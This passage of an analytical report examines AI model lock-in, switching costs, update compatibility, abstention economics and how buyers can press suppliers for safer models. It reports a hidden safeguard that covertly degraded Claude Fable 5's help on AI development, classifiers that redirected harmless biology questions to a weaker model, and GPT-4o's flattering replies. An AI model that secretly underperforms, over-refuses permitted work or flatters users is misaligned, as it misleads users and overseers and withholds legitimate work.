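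### Developers who can switch by changing a name

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, so changing models can be as simple as typing a different name. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) sent through the service. Most groups of new users abandoned a model quickly, but some early groups stayed much longer. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, as were about 40% of those who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. A much smaller share of later groups stayed with these models.

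Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. Sometimes a new model is the first that can do a job a developer has been unable to automate. The developer then builds software and habits around that model and has little reason to switch when rival models catch up. Models that didn't seem to be the first to do anything important, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no comparably loyal group of users.

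The records fit this explanation but don't prove it. Aubakirova and colleagues could see when and how much people used a model, but not their software or how hard it would have been to move it to another model. People who rush to try a new model may also be unusually committed developers who would stay longer with any model they liked. A user who makes a single request in a month counts as active that month, even after moving most of their work to another model. Groups using DeepSeek's models shrank and then partly recovered, apparently because some users tried alternatives, preferred DeepSeek and came back.

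Even in the most loyal groups, about 60% of users were no longer active by the fifth month. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who want to be able to change models, and many of its users write role-playing stories rather than use it for business. Employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study, and they present loyal early users as a valuable sign for investors. The data mostly excludes large companies with private arrangements.

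*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found rapid turnover. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

Developers can change models often while rarely changing suppliers. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mainly took usage from earlier Sonnet models. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's account of a workshop where Fradkin presented this finding, describes a wider pattern in which new models rarely draw demand from other makers' users. Many developers therefore seem willing to accept new behaviour from a supplier they already use. That is encouraging for buyers who hope their supplier will improve its model, but less so for buyers who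 want to threaten to leave.

### Businesses that use several models

According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on the spending of more than 70,000 businesses, 52% of those using either OpenAI or Anthropic use both. Anthropic's share of American businesses rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026, overtaking OpenAI's. Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, concludes that lock-in is low and switching costs are minimal.

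Spending records don't support quite so strong a conclusion. A company whose marketing department uses ChatGPT and whose programmers use Claude counts as a customer of both, even if neither department could easily change. Anthropic can also gain thousands of business customers without any of them leaving OpenAI. The figures do show that many businesses were willing to take on a second supplier, which involves some of the same work as switching. A company that has already signed a contract with Anthropic and checked its security can threaten to leave OpenAI more credibly than one that has done neither.

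Demirer and colleagues measured how much businesses on Microsoft's Azure cloud used each model. The share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. But in June 2025 most of those firms still put more than 90% of their usage through a single model. Demirer and colleagues think most were experimenting, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% of their usage to a second model. Nearly all the models in this sample came from OpenAI, so a firm that split its work evenly between two models might still have had only one supplier. The data are also well over a year old, and Azure has since begun offering Anthropic's models.

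More recent surveys also suggest that having access to a supplier differs from depending on it. In August 2026, VentureBeat looked at agent platforms, the software that companies use to build and coordinate AI agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise ran three of them. Companies wanted to avoid lock-in, and some also distrusted vendors' security and permission controls and wanted to impose their own. Most platforms in use are not the one a company mainly builds on. Of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69% called it their primary one, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Vendors know that a company loses little by dropping a platform it has barely used.

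### Moves made for price

Among developers on OpenRouter, the link between price and usage is weak. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage across models. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but in December 2025 they had only about a quarter of the usage. If switching were easy for everyone, cheaper models would probably draw more work away from expensive ones of similar quality.

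Developers responded much more strongly to price when they could save money without changing the model. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing these hosts, Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more usage. One explanation is that the model behaves the same on any host, so developers have almost nothing to retest when they switch. But OpenRouter's software sometimes picks a cheaper host automatically, which would make developers seem more responsive to price than they are. And the weak link between price and usage across different models may arise because expensive models are better in ways the benchmarks miss. The comparison is consistent with the work of adapting to a new model discouraging switching, but it can't show how much of the difference that work explains.

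Price sometimes drives large switches, such as the start-up Lindy's reported move to DeepSeek, and Verint's choice of Qwen3-32B also cut its costs. But businesses seem to save money more often by switching to a cheaper model from the same supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. Among Ramp's customers, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, while cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series drove the growth in usage. By Ramp's rough measure, which counts customers of routing services, only 6.4% of businesses paying for AI used open models.

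Companies can also divide work among models. At the software company Adobe, a cheaper model selects the relevant material for a marketing agent, and a larger model then works on it. Businesses can also use a router, software that sends each request to a chosen model, to give routine questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. Tetrate, which sells a router, says some of its customers no longer care which model they get. But these customers tend to start with one team, and they make automatic routing the default only after checking that the answers are as good as before and the costs are lower.

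Switching suppliers over price is evidence that a buyer can leave, but the supplier may respond only by cutting prices. Some large switches happen for other reasons, such as the Pentagon's in 2026, which resulted from a dispute over safeguards.

### Why the model can be cheap to change and the work expensive

A developer can change models by editing a name, but most companies in VentureBeat's survey needed weeks to switch. Editing the name only changes where the software sends its requests. Companies spend the weeks checking the new model's answers and changing whatever relied on the old ones. A consumer asking for recipe ideas can check a new model in a moment by reading a few replies, whereas the claims office would have to test its prompt and code, retrain its reviewers and perhaps obtain new approvals.

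Buyers can keep that work small by choosing a model that fits what they already have. Suppose the claims office relies on 20 features of its model's behaviour, and each rival has a 97% chance of sharing any given feature. The chance that a particular rival shares all 20 is only about 54%, but if the office can test five rivals, the chance that at least one fits is about 98%. These figures treat every match as independent, which isn't true of real models, but they show how a large choice of models can make switching easy even for a buyer with many hidden dependencies. Verint's procedure selects for fit by removing models that respond too slowly, abstain too often or don't produce the right format, and the remaining models need few changes to the system around them.

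The same method does little to help a buyer who wants the model to behave differently. If the claims office wants a model that admits when it doesn't know, it wants one of the 20 features to change. A wider choice of models makes it more likely that one of them does this well, but the office would still face the cost of behaviour lock-in, whichever supplier the model came from.

Competition can therefore be strong among models that fit the same workflow. Suppliers win customers by being cheaper, faster or more accurate at customers' existing tasks, and a model that abstains more may fail a buyer's tests before anyone considers its advantages. But buyers can change these tests. Verint's software accepted "I don't know" as an answer, and its staff counted such answers separately from errors. Verint could have rewritten one step of its procedure to look for a model that abstained more often,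 provided its customers' staff had time to deal with the unanswered questions.

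## Why a safer update can disrupt a working process

Suppose the hypothetical claims office's supplier releases, at the same price, a new version of its model that makes fewer mistakes and flags when it can't answer reliably. The office can still be worse off if it adopts the update, because of behaviour lock-in. One reason is that its reviewers have learned where the old model makes mistakes.

### How a more accurate system can make a team worse

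Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this problem and tested its effects on people. They imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the system for these patients and makes errors that the old version would have prevented.

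Engineers had been trying to preserve models' correct answers since at least 2016, according to the history in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026). Bansal and colleagues looked at what an update does to the person using the model. They defined a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

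A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old system is right for 950 of them while the new one is wrong for 20. Even if the old system got all 20 of those right, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 98%. The score is that high even though every new error falls where the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also defined compatibility for a single user. An update is "locally compatible" if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the overall score is a practical substitute.

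In the experiment, workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played a game in which an AI helper called Marvin labeled each of 150 boxes as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned a player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on boxes with particular visible features, such as blue squares, so players could learn when to distrust it.

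Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the features that signalled a failure stayed the same. In another, Marvin failed on only some of the boxes it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. In a third, it began to fail on boxes it used to get right. Compatible updates, which introduced no new kinds of error, improved players' results. Players in the third group did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Their performance later stabilized.

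The experiment is good evidence that an update can cost a team money during the transition, but it doesn't show that the team stays worse off. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 boxes, that improvement was worth 15 cents, less than the penalty for wrongly accepting a single box. Bansal and colleagues deliberately set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. With a smaller penalty, or thousands of boxes still to come, players would probably have earned more with the more accurate Marvin.

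Bansal and colleagues also trained simple prediction systems on real data about reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained each system on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Every replacement performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the replacement was wrong in 60% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much training data, so these scores may overstate the usual disruption.

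Ordinary training ignores what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

The "loss" is the number that training is meant to reduce, and the developer chooses λ. If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as any other error. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility could lower accuracy noticeably. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well.

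Even a perfect compatibility score wouldn't guarantee a smooth update for the claims office. The score covers only the cases the old version got right, so it doesn't show whether the update will disrupt software that compensates for the old version's errors, such as the office's rule for cutting inflated repair estimates.

### New errors in language models

Updated language models also get some answers wrong that earlier versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search, using human judgements as the standard. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human judgements more often than version 3.1 did. But it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had got right, a compatibility score of about 94%.

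When the researchers moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 using one prompt, the newer model got wrong 4.8% of the judgements the older one had got right. With another prompt, which made the model follow a rigid series of steps, the figure was 11.5%. They suspect that a small change at one step can alter the final judgement. If the same is true of other tasks, businesses that have added many detailed steps to their prompts will find updates more disruptive. Verint's old prompt kept working with new models, but Verint compared average scores, which can stay level while many individual answers change.

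Buyers could cope with an update more easily if they could predict which answers would get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign in five updates within model families and in the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, using six benchmarks, and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to an answer worked better. The researchers also showed that a system could send suspicious cases back to the old version, though this works only until the supplier retires that version.

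Developers can reduce the damage in several ways. MUSCLE, a training method that Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2024, cut the number of newly wrong answers by up to 40% when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates transplanting parts of one model into another to restore abilities that an update has damaged. Search systems need another kind of compatibility, because they often use a model to turn each document or image into a list of numbers. If a new version's numbers aren't comparable with the old ones, the business has to process its whole archive again.

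According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, most methods for keeping those numbers comparable use the old model as a reference while training the new one. A supplier can easily do this with its own models, but a rival doesn't normally have the old model. Compatible training could therefore make a supplier's updates easier to accept without making it easier to switch to a competitor. Buyers would face less behaviour lock-in but have a stronger reason to stay with their supplier.

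### What happens when a model starts to abstain

Suppose the claims office's model checks 10,000 documents a day (all figures in this example are invented). The updated model abstains on 5% of them, where the old one guessed, and behaves identically on the rest. An adjuster needs four minutes to deal with each of those 500 documents, or about 33 hours of work a day in total.

The office's original twelve senior adjusters could have worked 84 hours a day between them. The three who remain can work only 21, even if they do nothing else, which is enough to clear 315 documents. Each day the other 185 join a queue, which reaches 3,700 after 20 working days. Customers wait longer, and the manager sees that the service stopped working after the update.

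Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how often the old model guessed wrongly and how much those mistakes cost. If an adjuster's time costs $45 an hour, reviewing 500 documents a day costs $1,500. The table shows how much each avoided error must be worth to cover that cost, assuming the adjusters are always right.

| Share of old guesses that were wrong | Errors avoided per day | Break-even value per error |
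|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 25 | $60.00 |
| 20% | 100 | $15.00 |
| 40% | 200 | $7.50 |

If 40% of the guesses were wrong and the adjusters get 10% of the same documents wrong, the update avoids only 150 errors a day and the break-even value rises to $10 per error avoided. Many insurance mistakes cost far more than that, but the office may not bear the cost. If a customer wrongly receives nothing and never complains, the office saves money at the customer's expense. If half of the 200 wrong guesses are of this kind and the office ignores them, avoiding each of the other 100 must be worth at least $15 to the office to justify the update.

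The review work also shrinks once the office redesigns its process. Perhaps 300 of the 500 documents are unclear because a page is missing, and the software can automatically ask the customer for it. That leaves 200 documents a day for adjusters to review, which takes about 13 hours and costs $600. The three remaining adjusters can manage that. If each of the 200 avoided errors is worth $20, the office gains $4,000 a day and spends $600. At that rate, it would recover the redesign's assumed cost of $500,000 in about seven months. If each error is worth only $7.50, recovery takes more than two years. The redesign could remain useful through several model versions, but a manager with an annual budget might still turn it down.

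A compatibility score can penalize a model for abstaining, just as the pass mark in the office's test suite did. Suppose the old model was right on 9,600 of the 10,000 documents, including 300 of its 500 guesses. The new model gets 9,300 right and abstains on the 500. If the developer counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the score is 9,300 ÷ 9,600, or about 97%, even though the new model makes no new errors. A penalty for new errors that counted abstentions the same way would push the model back towards guessing. Developers can avoid this by counting abstentions separately, as Verint did.

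### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users. People who had built GPT-4o into their work had no time to prepare, and others missed its warm way of talking. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would be able to go back to GPT-4o, and within a week they could. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models that people depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

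GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in at least one respect. In OpenAI's tests, which used prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering or overly agreeable replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back were therefore asking for a manner that OpenAI was trying to tone down, though a user could reasonably want warmth without flattery. According to Altman, GPT-5 also seemed much less capable for part of its first day because the system that chose between its faster and more powerful versions broke down.

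On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and because they preferred its conversational style. It had since given newer models more personality and more settings for tone. By then, 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose it, the share among paying users was higher.

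Most users evidently moved on within six months, which suggests their dependence on the old behaviour was temporary. But they were individuals who could change a habit, and most didn't have a claims system to rebuild. Their protest also worked quickly.

### Objections to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually broad safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic told users when this happened, said that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

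The average hid large differences between users. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model.

Another safeguard drew stronger protests. Anthropic said in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness when someone asked for help developing advanced language models, and that the user would not be able to see this (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust the model's answers. On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore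 takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A buyer can't plan for a hidden loss of quality the way it can redesign its work around a visible fallback.

Business customers also objected to new data retention rules. Some had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or the model's replies. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required it to keep both for 30 days when a customer used Fable 5 or similarly capable models. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one worked. Hale (2026) reported in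 *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Microsoft offered the model to its customers in Microsoft 365 Copilot as a preview that an administrator had to switch on. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system that could detect misuse across related requests without giving OpenAI access to the prompts and replies.

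Anthropic later changed its approach. It said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that retained data. Banks and other firms have to notify all their customers and update contracts when they add a company to the list of those holding sensitive data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitoring still looks for misuse, but its warnings go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review them. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

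These customers had considerable leverage, and they used it to change a safety measure they found hard to accept. They didn't end the monitoring, but Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready, so it temporarily gave up a protection it had called essential. The new system also depends on customers acting on the warnings they receive.

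This case differs from the claims office's in two ways. Anthropic's customers could keep using its less capable models on their existing terms, so the new rule kept some of them from getting a more capable model but didn't disrupt the ones they already used. The safeguards also mainly protected people other than the customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, whereas an insurer that wants a model to flag questions it can't answer expects to benefit from that change.

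### What version pinning protects, and what it delays

Version pinning would have spared ChatGPT users the surprise of losing GPT-4o in August 2025. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API could keep using it after it disappeared from ChatGPT. A claims office that pins its model can run the new version on the same documents for a few weeks, review every answer that changes, and add a third outcome to its software before customers notice a difference.

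The office can also use pinning to put off a safer version. In the example with 200 wrong guesses a day, a six-month delay leaves about 25,000 wrong decisions in place. Nobody has to defend those errors, because nothing changed on the day they happened. If the office switched to the safer version, the queue of unanswered documents would be obvious by the first afternoon. A manager who worries about blame therefore has a reason to wait, even when the new version would save money.

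Pinning also protects buyers less than they may assume, because a supplier can change the safeguards around a model without releasing a new version. In Anthropic's tests, its August update cut redirections of Fable 5 users' biology questions to another model by about 85%. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answered blocked requests. A developer who had kept an application on Fable 5 since June would probably have seen the application's behaviour change. That change was welcome, but a supplier could tighten safeguards in the same way. Pinning also doesn't help when access stops, as it did for a time when a government order suspended Fable 5.

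### When customers are right to object

Some customers resist an update because it makes the product worse for them, not because of lock-in. A useful test for lock-in is whether the objection would disappear if the customer had all the time and money it needed to adjust. A biology teacher whose simple questions went to a weaker model couldn't have solved that by reorganising lessons. The 85% cut suggests that many of the blocked questions had been harmless, and Anthropic could reduce the restrictions while still blocking research topics such as virology and toxicology. Its choice in June was still defensible, because it believed that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

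The banks' objection to data retention was closer to lock-in. Much of their difficulty came from contracts, storage rules and approvals, and handling the data differently resolved many of their concerns. Some GPT-4o users complained because they needed time to move their work, which a later retirement date would have given them, while others just preferred the old model.

Greater caution isn't always an improvement for the claims office either. If the old model was right on 480 of its 500 guesses, the new version's abstentions prevent only 20 errors a day. Each error would have to cost at least $75 to justify the original $1,500 of review work, so the office might sensibly keep the old version for routine documents. The office probably doesn't know how often the old model's guesses were right, because its software never marked the doubtful cases. To find out, it could have adjusters decide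 a sample of the documents on which the new version abstains, without seeing the old model's answers, and then count how often the old model was right.

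## How switching costs change what a buyer can demand

A buyer can always ask its supplier for a safer model. The request carries more weight if the supplier believes the buyer would otherwise leave. If a safer rival charges the same price, it makes financial sense for a buyer to leave when:

(yearly harm with the present supplier − yearly harm with the rival) × years of use > switching cost

Harm here means the losses the buyer itself expects from the model's mistakes, such as refunds, corrections and legal claims.

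In an invented example, a mortgage lender uses a model to check applications. The model's mistakes cost the lender $400,000 a year, while a rival supplier's model would reduce that to $150,000. Switching would cost $600,000, and the lender expects to use whichever model it chooses for two years. The rival would save it $250,000 a year, or $500,000 in total, which is $100,000 less than the cost of switching, so the lender stays with its present supplier.

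The lender would switch only if the gap between the two models exceeded $300,000 a year. Its supplier can therefore fail to correct up to $300,000 a year of avoidable harm without losing the account.

Small changes to the figures reverse the decision. With a third year of use, the rival would save the lender $750,000, enough for the lender to leave. The lender would also leave if the move cost $450,000. The cost of leaving falls when a supplier retires a version, since the buyer then has to redo much of the work anyway. But fast progress in AI can discourage a move, because a lender that expects to replace its model again next year will count only one year of savings.

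Suppose $250,000 of the $600,000 would pay for new procedures to handle applications that the safer model declines to judge. The lender would have to spend that even if its present supplier released an equally safe model. It would willingly do so to save $500,000, but it can't get that model by threatening to leave. If the new procedures cost $550,000, the lender would turn down a safer model even from its present supplier, so behaviour lock-in would have removed its demand for one.

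### Competition before and after lock-in

The lender had more power before it chose a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer illustrate this with a model of two identical suppliers and one customer who buys twice. After the first purchase, the chosen supplier can charge almost as much as its rival's price plus the switching cost. Both suppliers foresee this, so they compete for the first purchase by offering a price below cost. If it costs $1 million to supply the customer each time and switching costs $600,000, the customer pays $400,000 the first time and $1.6 million the second. The total is $2 million, the same as without a switching cost.

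In this simple case the early discount fully compensates the customer for the later high price. Farrell and Klemperer give several reasons why it often doesn't. Suppliers may spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, or avoid very low prices because those prices attract customers who will never buy again. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise prices and profits, although they cite models in which small switching costs lower prices. In 2006 they knew of a laboratory experiment that supported their view on profits, but of no convincing evidence from real markets.

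They also note that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices. The mortgage lender will leave once the two together cost it $300,000 a year more than the rival would. If the supplier leaves $250,000 a year of avoidable harm in place, it can charge only about $50,000 a year more than the rival.

The supplier might earn more by fixing the model. Suppose the fix costs $100,000 a year. The supplier could then charge almost $300,000 more than the rival and keep almost $200,000 after paying for the fix, instead of the $50,000 it could earn by doing nothing. *Quality and Price Personalization* (2020) describes a similar pattern in an economic model where a seller learns what customers like from their first purchase, then offers them better quality at a price that captures the whole benefit.

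High switching costs don't by themselves give a supplier a reason to neglect safety. The supplier could fix the model and raise its price by the amount the lender saves from fewer mistakes. The lender would be no better off, but the mistakes would stop. Neglect becomes profitable when the supplier can't charge for the improvement, which can happen because the contract fixes the price, the supplier charges all its customers the same, or the lender can't tell that the model has improved.

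### When a contract cannot enforce quality

The economic analysis closest to the lender's situation is Farrell and Shapiro's *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (1989). It assumes that buyers spend money setting up a relationship with one seller and can't recover it if they leave. The seller chooses the quality of its product, which is unverifiable, meaning that the buyer may experience it but can't prove it to a court. A contract can therefore fix the price but can't enforce quality.

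These assumptions fit some safety demands better than others. The lender may be sure that its model guesses on doubtful applications, but struggle to prove in court which applications were doubtful. It could much more easily prove that the model approved a loan above its authorised limit. The lender could also write a test into the contract, such as a set of incomplete applications on which the model must abstain, but the supplier might then train the model to pass the test without making it more careful elsewhere.

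Farrell and Shapiro found that if sellers can observe buyers' set-up costs, the outcome can be efficient without a long-term contract, even though no contract can enforce quality. The lender's example suggests why. A supplier that knows the lender will tolerate a disadvantage of $300,000 a year can set its price accordingly, and it profits from any fix that is worth more to the lender than the supplier spends on it. The lender doesn't waste money on moving either, because the supplier knows how large a disadvantage would make it leave.

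A contract that protects the lender from high prices can make the model less safe. If the lender had fixed its price for two years at the rival's level, the supplier could not charge extra for the fix, which would cost it $100,000 a year. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Farrell and Shapiro's "Principle of Negative Protection" is that customers may do better with no contract at all if a contract can cover only some of the ways a seller might exploit them.

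*To invest or screen efficiently* (Bac, 2001) discusses a real case taken from the economist Oliver Williamson. The city of Oakland awarded its cable television franchise to a company that accepted a much lower price than its competitors. The city couldn't enforce signal quality through the contract, and many customers complained. The city had been able to choose among several companies before the award, but by then it was negotiating with one it couldn't easily replace. Bac's analysis suggests that the low price probably led the company to put too little effort into quality. This is a single case, but the city's position resembles that of a lender that chooses the cheapest model and later wants a more careful one.

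The outcome is worse when the supplier doesn't know each customer's switching costs. Suppose it serves ten lenders and has already fixed its model, which is now as good as the rival's. Switching would cost five of the lenders $100,000 each and the other five $600,000 each, or $50,000 and $300,000 a year over the two years. The supplier can't tell which are which. If it charges all ten just under $50,000 a year more than the rival, they all stay, and it collects almost $500,000 a year extra. If it charges just under $300,000 a year more, five leave, but the other five bring in almost $1.5 million a year extra. The supplier will choose the higher price if its ordinary price only covers its costs. The five that leave then spend $500,000 in total on moving to a model that is no safer.

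This illustrates one of the two bad outcomes that Farrell and Shapiro found, in which quality is efficient but buyers switch too much. The other is "inefficiently low quality with no buyer switching". A long-term contract could produce that outcome by locking in a price low enough to keep all ten lenders. The supplier would then also have no reason to pay for the fix. But Farrell and Shapiro showed that long-term price contracts can still be better overall than short-term ones when set-up costs are hidden, so a buyer can't simply avoid long-term contracts.

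They also found that a tax on switching could help, which seems to contradict the usual advice to make switching easier. A tax makes sense if buyers switch to an equally good product only to escape high prices. It would do harm if it stopped a lender from switching to a model that made fewer mistakes.

Hidden switching costs can also help a buyer, because a supplier that can't tell whether the buyer can leave may take an empty threat seriously. Farrell and Klemperer discuss economic models in which customers switch partly to show that their switching costs are low, and so get better terms later. Keeping a second supplier can show the same thing at a lower cost.

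Bester and Krähmer (2012) studied a seemingly simpler protection, the right to reject the product, in *Exit Options in Incomplete Contracts with Asymmetric Information*. They found that it leads to an efficient outcome if quality is verifiable or if everyone knows how much the buyer values it. When neither is true, simple contracts always fall short of that outcome, though more elaborate schemes, in which the parties send each other messages, can work in theory. For many AI buyers, neither condition holds. For example, the lender can't prove that its model guesses, and the supplier doesn't know what a wrongly approved mortgage costs the lender.

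### Complaining instead of leaving

Customers who can't easily leave can still complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit" (taking one's business elsewhere) from "voice" (an attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs"). Parents who dislike their child's school, for example, can move the child or complain to the principal.

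Hirschman saw that lock-in could either increase or reduce complaints. Customers who can't leave have more reason to complain, since they have no other remedy. But a complaint is more effective when the person making it might leave, so locked-in customers may decide that complaining is pointless.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models how a customer's value to a company affects customers' decisions to complain. In the model, a product sometimes turns out worse than expected, and the customer can make the effort to complain. The company then decides whether to offer compensation, and the customer leaves if it doesn't. Companies with fewer competitors earn more from each customer, so they lose more when one leaves. They are therefore more willing to compensate customers who complain, which makes complaining more worthwhile.

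Gans and colleagues tested this on tweets (4 million, according to the version published in 2021) sent to or about seven large American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. When an airline's flights from a city ran late, people from that city tweeted about the airline more, especially if it dominated the local airport. In a sample of public replies, the airlines answered more than 20% of tweets. They were more likely to reply to customers from places they dominated and to those who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. Gans and colleagues also cite a study by Beard, Macher and Mayo, which found fewer complaints to the American telecommunications regulator in more competitive markets.

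So customers with fewer alternatives seem to complain more, and companies don't simply ignore them. This counts against the most pessimistic view of lock-in, in which a supplier stops listening once a customer can't easily leave. It also fits Anthropic's willingness to rework its data retention rule after customers objected.

But a company can reply to a complaint without making its product safer. Miller (2016), commenting on the airline research before its publication, asked whether complaints had improved the airlines' performance or replaced the need for customers to leave. The data weren't enough to tell. In the economic model, the company compensates the customer for a failure but does nothing to prevent the next one. An AI supplier could likewise refund part of the lender's bill and leave the AI model unchanged.

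The compensation also depends on both sides believing that the buyer might leave. If the lender's supplier knows that moving would cost the lender more than it saved, the supplier has no reason to pay. An airline's dominance of an airport also differs from a switching cost, because a traveller there may have few other flights, whereas the lender has plenty of other models but finds it expensive to change to one.

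### When one model serves many customers

A supplier usually sells the same model to many customers. If some of them can leave easily, the supplier may have to make the model safer for everyone, including those locked in.

Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from each of 1,000 business customers, and that it would cost $5 million a year to stop its model from guessing. If more than 50 customers would otherwise leave, the fix saves more revenue than it costs. The remaining customers get the safer model too, even though they couldn't threaten to leave. This is a serious objection to the idea that lock-in prevents safety improvements, because a small share of customers who can switch may be enough to justify work that benefits every customer.

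Much depends on the preferences of customers who can easily switch. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) showed that a company with market power chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. The benefit to society depends on all buyers, so the company can provide too little quality or too much.

If the 50 mobile customers are lenders who want the model to abstain, they protect the locked-in customers. But the mobile customers might instead be advertising agencies that want quick copy and would leave if the model kept abstaining. The locked-in customers might all be lenders who would each save $250,000 a year with a more careful model, or $237.5 million in total. The supplier still has little reason to make the improvement if those lenders would stay without it and can't be charged for it.

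Suppliers can sometimes avoid this conflict by giving different customers different settings. Verint's tests of different prompts suggested that one model can abstain more or less often depending on its instructions. But a supplier that can tailor a model to each customer can also make it safer only for those who might leave, so locked-in customers no longer benefit from other customers' ability to switch.

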